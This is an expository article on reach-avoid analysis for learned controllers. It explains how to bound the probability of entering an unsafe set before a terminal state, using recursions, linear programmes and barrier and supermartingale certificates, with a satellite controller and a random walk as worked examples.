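# Reach-avoid analysis for learned controllers: bounding the probability of entering an unsafe set before a terminal state

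## What does it mean to bound the chance of failure before a run ends?

Reach-avoid analysis is the study of how likely a controlled random process is to enter an unsafe set of states before it reaches a state that ends the run. It is part of probability and control theory, and engineers use it for systems that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Often an engineer needs only an upper bound on the probability of failure, not its exact value. Such a bound is a number ε with a proof that the probability is at most ε.

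Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, mention aircraft that must reach their destinations in uncertain weather without colliding, and investors who want to reach a target wealth without falling below a minimum. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, studied the problem for neural network controllers; one example is a self-driving car that must arrive without leaving its lane. Nobody designs such a network's weights by hand, and an engineer can learn little about safety from reading them, so the analysis has to cover the process that the network and its surroundings produce together.

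### The controller and the process it steers

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, used a neural network trained in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, in orbit. The network points the satellite in a commanded direction by controlling three reaction wheels, flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite's body the opposite way. The team uploaded the network's weights and ran the network once per second. In the controller's first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, it brought the error on all three axes below 1 degree after 114 seconds.

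The state of this system is everything about the satellite at a given second that affects what happens next: its orientation relative to the goal, its rotation rates and the speeds of its wheels. The action is the set of three torque commands. Between one second and the next, disturbances act on the satellite and the sensors add noise, so a state and an action determine only a probability distribution over the next state. The transition kernel, P(B | s, a), describes this distribution by giving the probability that the next state lies in the set B when the current state is s and the action is a. Control engineers usually write it as an equation, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), where f represents the physics and w_t is a random disturbance that has the same distribution at every step and does not depend on the past. The kernel is then the probability, over w, that f(s, a, w) lands in B. The states,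 actions and transition kernel together form a Markov decision process (MDP), which does not specify how the actions are chosen.

The state must contain enough information for the kernel to give the distribution of the next state. Djebko and colleagues found that after power-on each wheel could fail to respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Two satellites with the same orientation and rotation rates would react differently to the same command if only one had responding wheels, so the state must include the condition of the wheels. It must also include the previous second's data, because the network takes that data as input along with the current readings.

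A controller, or policy, is a rule π for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and it may pick one definite action or draw the action at random. Putting the controller into the MDP gives the closed-loop kernel, the transition kernel of the states alone:

P_π(B | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(B | s, a),

with an integral in place of the sum if the actions are continuous. For a controller that always takes one definite action π(s), this is simply P(B | s, π(s)). The states now form a Markov process, in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, take this step before they define any probability of failure or success. It relies on a controller without memory. If the action depends on the whole history, Chatterjee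 and colleagues point out, the states need not form a Markov process at all.

### Frozen and learning controllers

The LeLaR network's weights stayed fixed throughout a manoeuvre. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and find it in most of the well-known successes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a numerical reward), from the Go program AlphaGo to controllers for stratospheric balloons. They argue against it for systems that still receive a reward signal after deployment and are too limited to be optimal. They also describe commercial systems that keep learning, such as the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, which collected data from its users and released an updated model every one and a half to two hours. Physical controllers can also be updated during use. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*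 (2026) describes an experiment with a real cart-pole, a standard balancing task, in which a small on-board computer ran the controller while a remote workstation periodically sent it new parameters.

If the controller's parameters are frozen and the transition kernel doesn't change, one closed-loop kernel P_π governs every step, but if the controller keeps learning, each update can change the closed-loop kernel in a way that depends on the data so far. An analyst can restore a single kernel by adding the parameters and the learner's stored data to the state, but must then account for every set of weights that learning might produce. A higher reward also doesn't guarantee safety. In small grid-world tasks, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) found in *SafeAdapt* that a controller adapted to a new task could lose its safe behaviour on the old one, even under a training method designed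 to limit forgetting.

Freezing the network's weights is not enough to keep the closed-loop kernel fixed. In the first LeLaR tests, the on-board software limited the torque on each wheel to the equivalent of 50 revolutions per minute per second, and the operators soon raised that limit to 100. The same network with a different torque limit has a different closed-loop kernel. A proof about the controller therefore has to cover everything between the network's output and the next state, and it holds for as long as all of that stays unchanged.

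### Hitting times and the three outcomes

Let the unsafe set U and the terminal set T be disjoint. The hitting time τ_U is the first step t = 0, 1, 2, … at which the state is in U, or infinity if there is no such step. The hitting time τ_T has the same definition with T in place of U.

Both are stopping times, which means that observing the process up to step t is enough to tell whether the time has arrived. This is easy to get wrong in practice. Djebko and colleagues date the start of steady pointing from the earliest moment after which all three errors remain below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. On the first flight that moment was 10:45:18, but it could not be identified until 15 seconds later, so it is not a stopping time. The end of the 15-second window is a stopping time, and it becomes the hitting time of a set once the state includes a count of consecutive seconds within 1 degree.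 Proofs about hitting times follow the process one step at a time and halt it at the first hit, so the past alone must determine whether it has halted.

Failure is the event τ_U < τ_T, and its probability is the failure probability. The reach-avoid probability is that of the opposite order, τ_T < τ_U. Because U and T are disjoint, the two times can be equal only if both are infinite. Every run therefore has exactly one of three outcomes, and

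Pr(τ_U < τ_T) + Pr(τ_T < τ_U) + Pr(τ_U = τ_T = ∞) = 1.

Suppose a proof shows that the failure probability is at most ε. By the identity, the reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − ε − Pr(τ_U = τ_T = ∞). The last term is the probability that the run never ends, so the bound simplifies to 1 − ε only if the run ends with probability one. For example, a car that parks in its lane for good never leaves the lane, but it also never reaches its destination. Chatterjee and colleagues assume in their main theorem that every run ends. Žikelić and colleagues instead impose a condition strong enough to force arrival, and note that a weaker form suffices for only avoiding the unsafe set.

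All three probabilities depend on where the run starts, so Badings and colleagues count a controller as verified only if its reach-avoid probability meets the required threshold from every state in a given initial set. Their experiments use thresholds of up to 99.9999 percent.

### Why the terminal state matters

If a process fails with probability 0.001 at each step, regardless of what has happened before, and cannot end any other way, its probability of failing within n steps is 1 − 0.999^n. This probability is about 9.5 percent after 100 steps, 63 percent after 1,000 and more than 99 percent after 5,000. For any constant risk per step above zero, however small, no bound below one holds over an unlimited run.

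Now let the process also end safely with probability 0.099 at each step. It continues with probability 0.9, so it fails at exactly step k with probability 0.9^(k−1) × 0.001. The sum over all k is

0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.099) = 0.01.

The risk per step is the same as before, and the failure probability is 1 percent. The failure probability depends on the ratio between the chance of failing and the chance of ending safely at each step. If the chance of a safe ending falls to 0.009 per step, the failure probability rises to 10 percent, even though the risk per step stays the same.

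Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, study a three-state system that gives these numbers for one value of its parameter. In the starting state, the controller can either act, with the probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 just described, or wait, which leaves the state unchanged. A controller that acts at only half of the steps, chosen at random, halves both the risk of failure and the chance of a safe ending per step, so the failure probability stays at 1 percent. A controller that always waits has a failure probability and a reach-avoid probability of zero.

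Suppose a coin toss before the first step decides whether the controller acts at every step or waits forever. The controller then fails with probability 0.5 percent, reaches the terminal set with probability 49.5 percent, and does neither with probability 50 percent. Failure is indeed at most 0.5 percent, but success is far below 99.5 percent because half of the runs are expected never to end. Omidi and colleagues use this kind of randomization to show that, when a designer limits the failure probability, such a controller can achieve a higher reach-avoid probability than every stationary controller that respects the limit, by a margin arbitrarily close to one. Chatterjee and colleagues, who set no such limit and assume that runs end, had earlier proved that a deterministic stationary controller is optimal under mild conditions.

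The analyst decides which states belong to U and T, and a bound means little unless that choice is stated. The LeLaR team judged that rotation faster than 20 degrees per second could strain the satellite's flexible antenna rods and weaken its communications and power supply. Above that rate, a monitoring program separate from the network switches the controller off and leaves the satellite idle, tumbling but still gaining power from its solar panels. Each such shutdown is a failure if U contains every state above 20 degrees per second. But if U contains only states in which the satellite is damaged, the idle state can belong to T, and the same flight counts as ending safely.

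The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes, or 900 steps. If an analyst adds a clock to the state and counts the time-out as terminal, every run is certain to end. But "reaching the terminal set" then includes runs in which the satellite never pointed where it should.

A time limit can also be set through the horizon, the number of steps over which the probability is calculated. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) defines the reach-avoid probability for a finite or infinite horizon H. With a finite horizon, the third outcome is that the process is still running after H steps. In the example with the 1 percent risk and H = 10, the process has failed with probability 0.65 percent, ended safely with probability 64.5 percent and is still running with probability 34.9 percent. A longer horizon never lowers the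 probability of failing or of ending safely. An upper bound on failure over an infinite horizon therefore holds for every finite horizon, but a lower bound on reaching the terminal set may not.

A finite-horizon requirement should specify whether the process must reach the target at some moment before the deadline or be in it at the deadline. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros, 2012) makes this distinction in continuous time. A process that enters the target but has left it by the deadline satisfies only the first, weaker requirement, unless the run stops on arrival.

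### A random walk with two ends

A walk on the integers from 0 to 10 has all of these parts and can be worked through by hand. It starts at 3. From any state between 1 and 9, it steps up by one with probability 0.4 and down by one with probability 0.6. State 10 is unsafe and state 0 is terminal. The state might represent a pointing error in coarse units, under a frozen controller that reduces the error more often than not. The model has no actions because the two probabilities already describe the closed-loop kernel.

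This walk almost surely ends. From any state between 1 and 9, at most nine downward steps in a row lead to 0, and the probability of nine such steps is 0.6^9, slightly more than 0.01. So if the walk is still going, it ends within the next nine steps with probability at least 0.01, whatever happened before. The probability that it is still going after n blocks of nine steps is therefore at most 0.99^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The third outcome, in which the walk never ends, thus has probability zero, so a proof that the walk hits 10 first with probability at most ε also proves that it reaches 0 first with probability at least 1 − ε.

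The ratio of per-step risks doesn't give the failure probability here because the risk depends on the state. It is zero at 3, where failure is seven steps away, and 0.4 at 9. The walk climbs directly from 3 to 10 with probability 0.4^7, or about 0.0016. The failure probability is larger than this because the walk can also slip back and still reach 10 without touching 0, in infinitely many ways.

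## How is the probability computed when the kernel is known?

We relate the failure probability at each state to the failure probabilities at the states reachable in one step, because we can't add up the probabilities of infinitely many routes one by one.

Fix the controller, and let h_n(s) be the probability that a run from s enters U within n steps without entering T first. With no steps left, h_0 is 1 on U and 0 everywhere else. For n ≥ 1,

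h_n(s) = 1 if s is in U,

h_n(s) = 0 if s is in T,

h_n(s) = Σ_{s'} P_π(s' | s) h_{n−1}(s') otherwise.

The third line follows from the Markov property. A run that starts outside both sets must take a step. If that step leads to s', the rest of the run behaves like a new run from s' with n − 1 steps left, and the sum averages over the possible next states. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.

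In the walk between 0 and 10, h_1 is 0.4 at state 9 and zero at every lower state. Each further step of the recursion makes the value positive at the next state down, so state 3 first has a positive value at n = 7. That value is 0.16 percent, the probability of climbing directly to 10. With nine steps, the probability rises to 0.44 percent because seven paths with one downward step also reach 10 in time.

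*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) proves this recursion for systems whose state combines a discrete mode with continuous quantities. Its running example is a building where only one heater can be on at a time while the room temperatures drift. The paper also derives a recursion for the probability of staying safe and shows that the two probabilities always add up to one. Its problem has no terminal set. With one, subtracting the failure probability from one no longer gives the reach-avoid probability, because some runs may not yet have reached either set.

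### Removing the deadline

As n grows, h_n(s) never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it converges to a limit h(s), the failure probability over an infinite horizon. Taking the limit on both sides of the recursion gives a system of linear equations in which h is 1 on U, 0 on T, and equal to the expected value of h at the next state everywhere else.

For the walk, the equations are h(0) = 0, h(10) = 1 and h(i) = 0.4 h(i+1) + 0.6 h(i−1) in between. Splitting the left side into 0.4 h(i) + 0.6 h(i) and rearranging gives

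h(i+1) − h(i) = 1.5 × (h(i) − h(i−1)).

Each state therefore adds 1.5 times as much failure probability as the state below it did. Summing these increments, and scaling them so that h(10) = 1, gives

h(i) = (1.5^i − 1) / (1.5^10 − 1).

From state 3, the failure probability is 2.375 / 56.665, or about 4.2 percent. Runs that climb directly to failure account for about one twenty-fifth of that, and the rest comes from runs that step back at least once. From state 9, the failure probability is 66 percent, although the chance of failing on the next step is only 40 percent.

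The linear system can have more than one solution. For example, a process might move from its starting state s to U with probability 0.1, to T with probability 0.4, and to a state w that it never leaves with probability 0.5. The equation for w is h(w) = h(w), which any number c satisfies, so h(s) = 0.1 + 0.5c. The true failure probability from w is zero, so the correct solution has c = 0 and h(s) = 0.1. Setting c = 1 also solves the system but gives h(s) = 0.6, the probability of failing plus the probability of never ending.

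The failure probability h is always the smallest nonnegative solution. Let g be any nonnegative solution. Then g ≥ h_0 everywhere, because both equal 1 on U and h_0 is zero elsewhere. If g ≥ h_{n−1} everywhere, then the expected next value of g is at least that of h_{n−1}, so g ≥ h_n. By induction, g is at least as large as every h_n, and therefore at least as large as their limit h.

If every run ends with probability one, the equations have only one bounded solution. Two bounded solutions agree on U and T, so after n steps of averaging their difference is at most a constant times the probability that the run is still going, which tends to zero. In a finite chain with traps like w, a program can search the transition graph for states from which no path leads to U without passing through T, and set h to zero there. The equations for the remaining states then have a single solution.

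Running the recursion for a finite number of steps instead of solving the equations understates the risk, because every h_n is too low. A second recursion, which starts from 1 on every state outside T, gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Its value after n steps is the probability that the run has not ended safely by then. In the earlier process with a failure probability of 1 percent, the two recursions give 0.65 and 35.5 percent after 10 steps, and 0.99997 and 1.003 percent after 100. If some runs never end, the two bounds do not meet. In the chain with the trap w, the lower bound never rises above 0.1 and the upper bound never falls below 0.6.

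### Choosing the actions

So far the controller was fixed. If it is still open, the third line of the recursion becomes a choice among actions:

h_n(s) = min_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) h_{n−1}(s').

This gives the lowest failure probability that any controller can achieve, and taking the minimising action at each state and step achieves it. With a maximum in place of the minimum, the recursion gives the failure probability of the worst controller. This is an upper bound for every learned network that could run in the same system, and we can compute it without examining the network. The bound is rarely useful because it also covers controllers that steer straight into the unsafe set.

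This method is dynamic programming. The best continuation from s' doesn't depend on how the run got there, so one backward pass determines every choice. In *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Amin, Abate and colleagues treated safety verification as an optimal control problem. Abate and colleagues later proved that the recursion gives the lowest possible failure probability over a finite horizon. A controller that attains this probability is guaranteed to exist if the set of actions is finite. For continuous actions, they proved existence under a compactness condition.

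Two years later, *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) introduced the version with a target, according to *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (Haesaert, Babuska and Abate, 2014). Its value is 1 on T, 0 on U and the largest expected next value elsewhere, so this version maximises the reach-avoid probability.

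With a deadline, the best action can depend on the time left. Suppose a fast action reaches T with probability 0.9 and U with probability 0.1, while a slow action reaches T with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. With one step left, the fast action is better. With two steps left, it is better to use the slow action first and then the fast one if T has not been reached, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The best controller therefore uses the slow action until the last step, then the fast one. Without a deadline, it would always use the slow action and reach T with probability 1.

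For the infinite horizon, Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the maximal reach-avoid probability is again the smallest nonnegative solution, among functions bounded by one, of the corresponding equation with a maximum over actions. If every run ends, as they assume, any stationary controller that picks a maximising action in each state is optimal.

Without that assumption, picking maximising actions may not give an optimal controller. In the three-state system from the previous section, let β be the probability that a run fails if the controller always acts. The highest possible reach-avoid probability is then 1 − β. Acting preserves this value on average, and waiting also preserves it because the state doesn't change. A controller built from the equation might therefore wait forever and never reach the target. In the terminology of Chatterjee and colleagues, an optimal controller must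 be both "thrifty", meaning that its actions lose none of the attainable probability, and "equalizing", meaning that the probability still attainable is eventually realised. A controller that waits forever is thrifty, but it isn't equalizing because it never realises that probability.

### When the table of states becomes too large

All of this assumes that a computer can store one number per state, which is impossible when the states are continuous. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into a grid. Abate, Katoen and colleagues describe approximating the system by a finite Markov chain and then analysing the chain. If the kernel varies smoothly enough with the state, the analyst can also use the grid spacing to compute a bound on the error.

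A grid needs too many points when the state has many variables. Omidi and colleagues computed safe sets for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity. They used 201 points for each and 81 torque values, which makes about 3.3 million state-action pairs. The state of the InnoCube satellite takes at least nine numbers: three for orientation, three for rotation rates and three for wheel speeds. At the same resolution, that is more than 10^20 states, which is far too many even though fixing the controller removes the actions from the count.

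A grid also replaces the kernel with an estimate. For each state-action pair in the pendulum problem, Omidi and colleagues drew 100 random disturbances and moved each resulting state to the nearest grid point. They note that their guarantees hold for the estimated finite model and don't automatically extend to the continuous one.

An analyst can use the smallest-solution property to avoid the grid. The induction argument above requires only that g be at least its expected next value, not equal to it. In a finite chain, the failure probability is therefore the solution to a linear programme that minimises the sum of g(s) over all states, subject to g ≥ 0, g = 1 on U, and g(s) ≥ Σ_{s'} P_π(s' | s) g(s') outside U and T. Any g that satisfies these constraints is an upper bound on the failure probability. The analyst can therefore search only functions with a manageable number of parameters,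 and the resulting bound is still valid but may be looser.

Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, did this for the maximal reach-avoid probability with continuous states and a finite horizon. They wrote the unknown function at each step as a weighted sum of M bell-shaped curves, so that the programme had only M unknown weights. One constraint for every state and action still made infinitely many, so they imposed the constraints only at N randomly drawn pairs, with

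N ≥ (2/v) × (M + ln(1/δ)).

With confidence 1 − δ over the draw, the resulting function violates the constraints on at most a fraction v of all pairs, measured by the sampling distribution. For v = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 4,184 samples when M = 100 and about 40,184 when M = 1,000. The number of samples doesn't depend directly on the dimension, but higher dimensions usually need more curves.

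In the test problem, a controller had to bring a randomly disturbed point into a small box within five steps. With four dimensions, counting states and actions together, the predicted success probability differed from the simulated one by 0.07 on average. The difference was 0.10 with six dimensions and 0.22 with eight, where each step of the recursion took about 16 minutes to compute. Most grids cannot handle eight dimensions, but an average error of 0.22 is too large to be useful for a system that must fail less than once in a thousand runs. Sampling also weakens the guarantee, because the function may fall below the true value wherever the constraints fail, and errors at one step carry over to the next.

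*Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2015), from the same group, avoids sampling by replacing the infinitely many constraints with matrix conditions that a solver can check exactly, so its upper bounds hold everywhere. The method handled problems with more than 20 dimensions of state and action, but it requires a kernel made of Gaussian distributions whose means are linear in the state and action, plus a constant, and the bounds can be loose. An upper bound on the reach-avoid probability limits how well any controller can do, but it does not show that a particular controller performs well. To bound the probability of failure from above, the analyst has to swap the roles of U and T.

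Haesaert and colleagues use regression instead. They draw random states and, for each state and action, simulate many next states. They average the value function over those next states, pick the best action for each starting state, and fit a smooth function through the results. They then use that function as the value function for the preceding time step, and repeat this back to the start. The method needs only samples from the kernel, not a formula for it. Unlike a grid's error bound, which is certain, its error bound holds with a chosen confidence level, but Haesaert and colleagues report that it is generally tighter.

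### Maximising success under a cap on failure

When a designer caps the failure probability, a lottery between two controllers can do better than every stationary controller, as Omidi and colleagues showed.

In the three-state system with β = 0.2, acting ends the run safely with probability 0.08, fails with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Suppose the designer caps the failure probability at 0.16. A stationary controller acts with some fixed probability p at each step. If p is positive, however small, the run eventually ends, and it ends in failure with probability 0.02p / (0.02p + 0.08p) = 0.2, which is above the cap. The only stationary controller within the cap has p = 0, so it waits forever and never reaches the target.

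Now suppose the controller makes one random choice before the first step. With probability 0.8 it acts at every step, and with probability 0.2 it waits forever. It fails with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which equals the cap, and reaches the target with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The controller can track the time instead of remembering the outcome of the lottery. If it acts at each step with the probability that a run still in the starting state at that time won the lottery, every outcome has the same probability as before. The probability of acting starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.58 after ten steps and 0.33 after twenty. The controller is therefore more likely to take the risk early than late, which is impossible for a stationary controller.

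Such a lottery satisfies the cap only on average over the draw. If the draw selects the option to act, that run fails with probability 0.2, which exceeds the cap. The lottery is therefore unsuitable when the cap must hold for each run given everything known at the time, including the result of the draw.

For larger finite systems, Omidi and colleagues find the optimum with a linear programme. They treat U and T as sets that the process never leaves, so the long-run fraction of time in T, averaged over runs, equals the probability of reaching it. The unknowns are the long-run fractions of time for each state and action, and the flow of probability from the start to those states and actions. The cap on failure is one more linear constraint. The solution gives two stationary controllers and a rule for switching once, at random, from the first to the second. In the three-state system, the controller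 switches from acting to waiting with probability 1/41 before each action, so it again waits forever in 20 percent of runs.

The larger test concerns a ship that must travel down a windy river to a port without hitting an island or the banks, and can anchor safely in a patch of shallow water. Without an effective cap on the probability of failure, the best controller reaches the port with probability 66.9 percent and fails in all other runs. With a cap of 15 percent, the best controller reaches the port with probability 40.1 percent and anchors permanently with probability 44.9 percent. With a cap of 5 percent, these probabilities are 8.3 percent and 86.7 percent.

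The advantage of switching was modest here. With a cap of 6.78 percent, the switching controller reached the port with probability 16.0 percent, against 13.8 percent for a stationary controller built from the same solution. That relative gain of about 16 percent was the largest among the 12 caps tested, and three caps showed no gain. The comparison may overstate the advantage, since the stationary controller comes from an earlier method and is not necessarily the best of its kind. Omidi and colleagues prove that a stationary controller is always good enough when the only goal is to avoid failure.

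### Survival over long runs

Some systems have no terminal set and almost surely fail if run forever. Their infinite-horizon failure probability is 1 from every state, so it can't distinguish a good controller from a bad one. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead analyzes how fast the probability of survival declines.

Let Z(t, s) be the probability that a run from s has not failed by step t. It obeys the same kind of recursion as before: Z(t+1, s) is the expected value of Z(t, s') at the next state, with Z fixed at zero after failure. Each step applies the same linear operation to a function of the state, much as repeated multiplication by a matrix acts on a vector. After many steps the largest eigenvalue γ dominates, and

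Z(t, s) ≈ c × φ(s) × γ^t,

where φ is the matching eigenfunction and c is a constant. The eigenvalue, between 0 and 1, gives the fraction of surviving runs that survive one more step in the long run. The eigenfunction compares states: if φ is twice as large at one state as at another, a run from there is twice as likely to be safe at a distant time. The approximation requires that every safe state can be reached from every other before failure, and that no other eigenvalue is as large in absolute value as γ.

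The random walk illustrates this if it stays at 0 with probability 0.6 and steps up with probability 0.4, instead of ending there. It then eventually fails with probability one. Its largest eigenvalue is about 0.9987, so in the long run about 0.13 percent of the surviving runs fail at each step, and half of them fail within about the next 540 steps. A run from state 9 is 0.35 times as likely to survive to a distant time as a run from state 0.

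Jang and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the eigenfunction from recorded transitions, without a model of the kernel. They tested it on a robotic arm that had to pour almonds from a bowl into a pan without spilling any. At each step, a controller trained on human demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the network scored them for safety. Executing the action with the tenth-highest score worked best. The highest-scoring action did worse, which they attribute to the scores being unreliable for actions unlike those in the training data. Each setting had only 20 trials, and training relied on 203 recorded failures, which would be impractical to collect on many systems. The scores rank actions by estimated safety but don't bound the failure probability, because neither the network nor the long-run approximation comes with an error bound.

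If the walk can again end safely at state 0, and the process never leaves that state, some runs survive forever, so the largest eigenvalue γ is exactly 1. The eigenvalue equation then becomes the linear system for the infinite horizon again. Its eigenfunction, scaled to equal 1 at state 0, is the reach-avoid probability 1 − h, which is 0.958 from state 3 and 0.339 from state 9.

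## How can a certificate bound the probability without computing it?

A certificate is a function of the state whose checked properties prove a bound on the probability. The functions that satisfy the constraints of the linear programme for finite chains are examples. An analyst checks these properties by looking only one step ahead from each state. The induction argument proves that the bound holds. Another proof, which uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, follows the process along a run and extends to arrival, deadlines and continuous time.

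### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random sequence M_0, M_1, … whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. If it is also never negative, then for every λ > 0

Pr(M_t ≥ λ for some t) ≤ E[M_0] / λ.

For example, a gambler who starts with 1 euro, cannot borrow, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding 20 euros. This follows from Ville's inequality, which covers all moments at once. Markov's inequality gives the same bound only for a single moment fixed in advance, which is not enough to bound the probability of ever entering U.

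To prove it, let σ be the first step at which M_t ≥ λ, and hold the sequence at its value from then on. Since σ is a stopping time, the held sequence is still a supermartingale: it moves as before until σ and doesn't move afterwards. Its expected value after n steps is therefore at most E[M_0]. If σ ≤ n, that value is at least λ, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

λ × Pr(σ ≤ n) ≤ E[M_0].

Dividing by λ and letting n grow gives the inequality.

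### The barrier bound

Let V be a function of the state that satisfies three conditions: V ≥ 0 everywhere, V ≥ λ > 0 on U, and Σ_{s'} P_π(s' | s) V(s') ≤ V(s) at every state s outside U and T. Then

Pr(τ_U < τ_T) ≤ V(s_0) / λ,

where s_0 is the starting state. The best choice of λ is the least value of V on U. Control theorists call V a barrier certificate, since a run has to climb from V(s_0) to λ before it can fail.

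For the proof, let M_t = V(s_t) until the process first hits U or T, and keep M constant from then on. M is a supermartingale because the third condition applies before the hit and M doesn't change afterward. If a run fails, M reaches at least λ, and by Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most V(s_0)/λ.

For the walk between 0 and 10, one choice is V(x) = 1.5^x. The expected next value is 1.5^x × (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5) = 1.5^x, so the third condition holds with equality. From state 3, the failure probability is at most 1.5^3 / 1.5^10 = 1.5^(−7), or about 5.9 percent, compared with the exact value of 4.2 percent. The function V(x) = x also works, since its expected value falls by 0.2 per step, but it gives a looser bound of 3/10, or 30 percent.

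The proof places no condition on how V changes inside T, because M stops when the run first enters T. In the earlier variant of the walk, which steps up from 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays there, the expected next value of 1.5^x at state 0 is 1.2, above the current value of 1. The chance of hitting 10 before 0 is still at most 5.9 percent. This walk almost surely hits 10 eventually, but the certificate covers a run only up to its first visit to T.

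An analyst who also wants safety after arrival can require that V not rise in expectation inside T either. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that this stronger certificate cannot prove a bound below one if Gaussian noise disturbs the state at every step and the safe set is bounded, because every run then eventually leaves the safe set. This holds even if the process is very likely to reach T first.

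### What makes a certificate tight

| V(x) for the walk | Expected change of V in one step | Failure bound from state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | falls by 0.2 | 30% |
| 1.4^x | falls by 1.1% of V | 9.5% |
| 1.5^x | none | 5.9% |
| 1.5^x − 1 | none | 4.2% (exact) |
| 1.6^x | rises by 1.5% of V | not a certificate |

The last function would give a bound of 1.6^(−7), or 3.7 percent, which is below the true failure probability. The function fails the one-step check at every state from 1 to 9.

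If every run ends, V(s_0) equals the expected value of V at the end of the run plus the total expected decrease in V during the run. The bound is exact when V(s_0) consists only of λ times the probability of entering U, and it loosens as other contributions grow. With V(x) = x, the starting value of 3 is the sum of 10 × 0.042 = 0.42 from runs that fail and 2.58 from an expected decrease of 0.2 per step over an average of 12.9 steps. With V(x) = 1.5^x, V does not decrease in expectation, but runs that end safely at state 0 still contribute because V = 1 there. Subtracting 1 from V removes that contribution and makes the bound exact.

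A tight certificate is therefore zero on T, constant on U and equal to its expected next value elsewhere, which makes it a multiple of the failure probability h. But an analyst doesn't need to match h everywhere. An expected decrease in V at a state loosens the bound only in proportion to how often runs from s_0 visit that state, so a crude V has little effect on the bound in regions that the controller rarely enters, though it must still satisfy the conditions there.

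### Proving arrival as well as avoidance

For the walk, a separate argument showed that every run ends. Žikelić and colleagues prove avoidance and arrival with one function, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. Let p < 1 be the required reach-avoid probability and let L = 1/(1 − p), so that L = 100 for p = 0.99. The function V must be continuous and satisfy four conditions:

1. V(s) ≥ 0 at every state.
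2. V(s) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. V(s) ≥ L at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at most V(s) − ε at every state outside T where V(s) ≤ L.

If such a V exists, the process reaches T before U with probability at least p from every initial state.

For the proof, let σ be the first step at which the process is in T or V is at least L. Let M_t = V(s_t) before σ. From σ on, let M_t be 0 if the process is in T at σ, and L otherwise. Neither value exceeds V(s_σ), so the expected value of M falls by at least ε at each step before σ. By Ville's inequality with λ = L, the probability that M ever reaches L is at most V(s_0)/L ≤ 1 − p.

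It remains to show that σ is finite. At each step,

E[M_{t+1}] ≤ E[M_t] − ε × Pr(σ > t).

Because M can't go below zero, the total decline can't exceed V(s_0), so ε × Σ_t Pr(σ > t) ≤ V(s_0). The sum is the expected value of σ, which is therefore at most V(s_0)/ε. (The appendix by Žikelić and colleagues omits the division by ε, but this doesn't affect the theorem.) Since its expected value is finite, σ is finite with probability one, so M reaches 0 or L with probability one. It reaches L with probability at most 1 − p, so it reaches 0 with probability at least p. When M reaches 0, the process has reached T without first visiting U, where V is at least L.

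For the walk, V(x) = x/3 satisfies the conditions with p = 0.7 and ε = 1/15. It also implies that runs from state 3 last at most 15 steps on average, close to the true average of 12.9. The exact certificate 1.5^x − 1 doesn't qualify, even after rescaling, because its expected value never falls. Adding 0.1x makes the expected value fall by 0.02 per step, and dividing the sum by 2.675 makes the value at state 3 equal to 1. The resulting function certifies p = 95.4 percent, against a true value of 95.8 percent, so requiring a strict decrease weakens the bound only slightly here.

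If ε could be zero, the theorem would be false. The earlier chain moves from s to U with probability 0.1, to T with probability 0.4, and to the trap w with probability 0.5. If V is 1 at s, 10 on U, and 0 on T and at w, its expected next value is 1 at s and 0 at w, so V never rises in expectation. This correctly bounds the probability of failure by 0.1. But if V also certified arrival, it would give p = 0.9, when the process reaches T with probability only 0.4. With ε > 0, the fourth condition can't hold at w, since V never changes there. The condition can be avoided at w only by making V(w) larger than L, which treats the trap like an unsafe state. At s, the condition then requires 0.6L < 1, so p must be below 0.4.

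A certificate also can't prove p = 1 if U isn't empty. L would have to be infinite, but V is continuous on a closed, bounded state space, so it has a finite maximum. The starting value V(s_0) can't be zero either, because the fourth condition makes V at least ε at any starting state outside T. The ratio V(s_0)/L is therefore always positive, however safe the system is. If U is empty, the third condition disappears, and a strict decrease in V everywhere outside T proves that the system reaches T with probability one.

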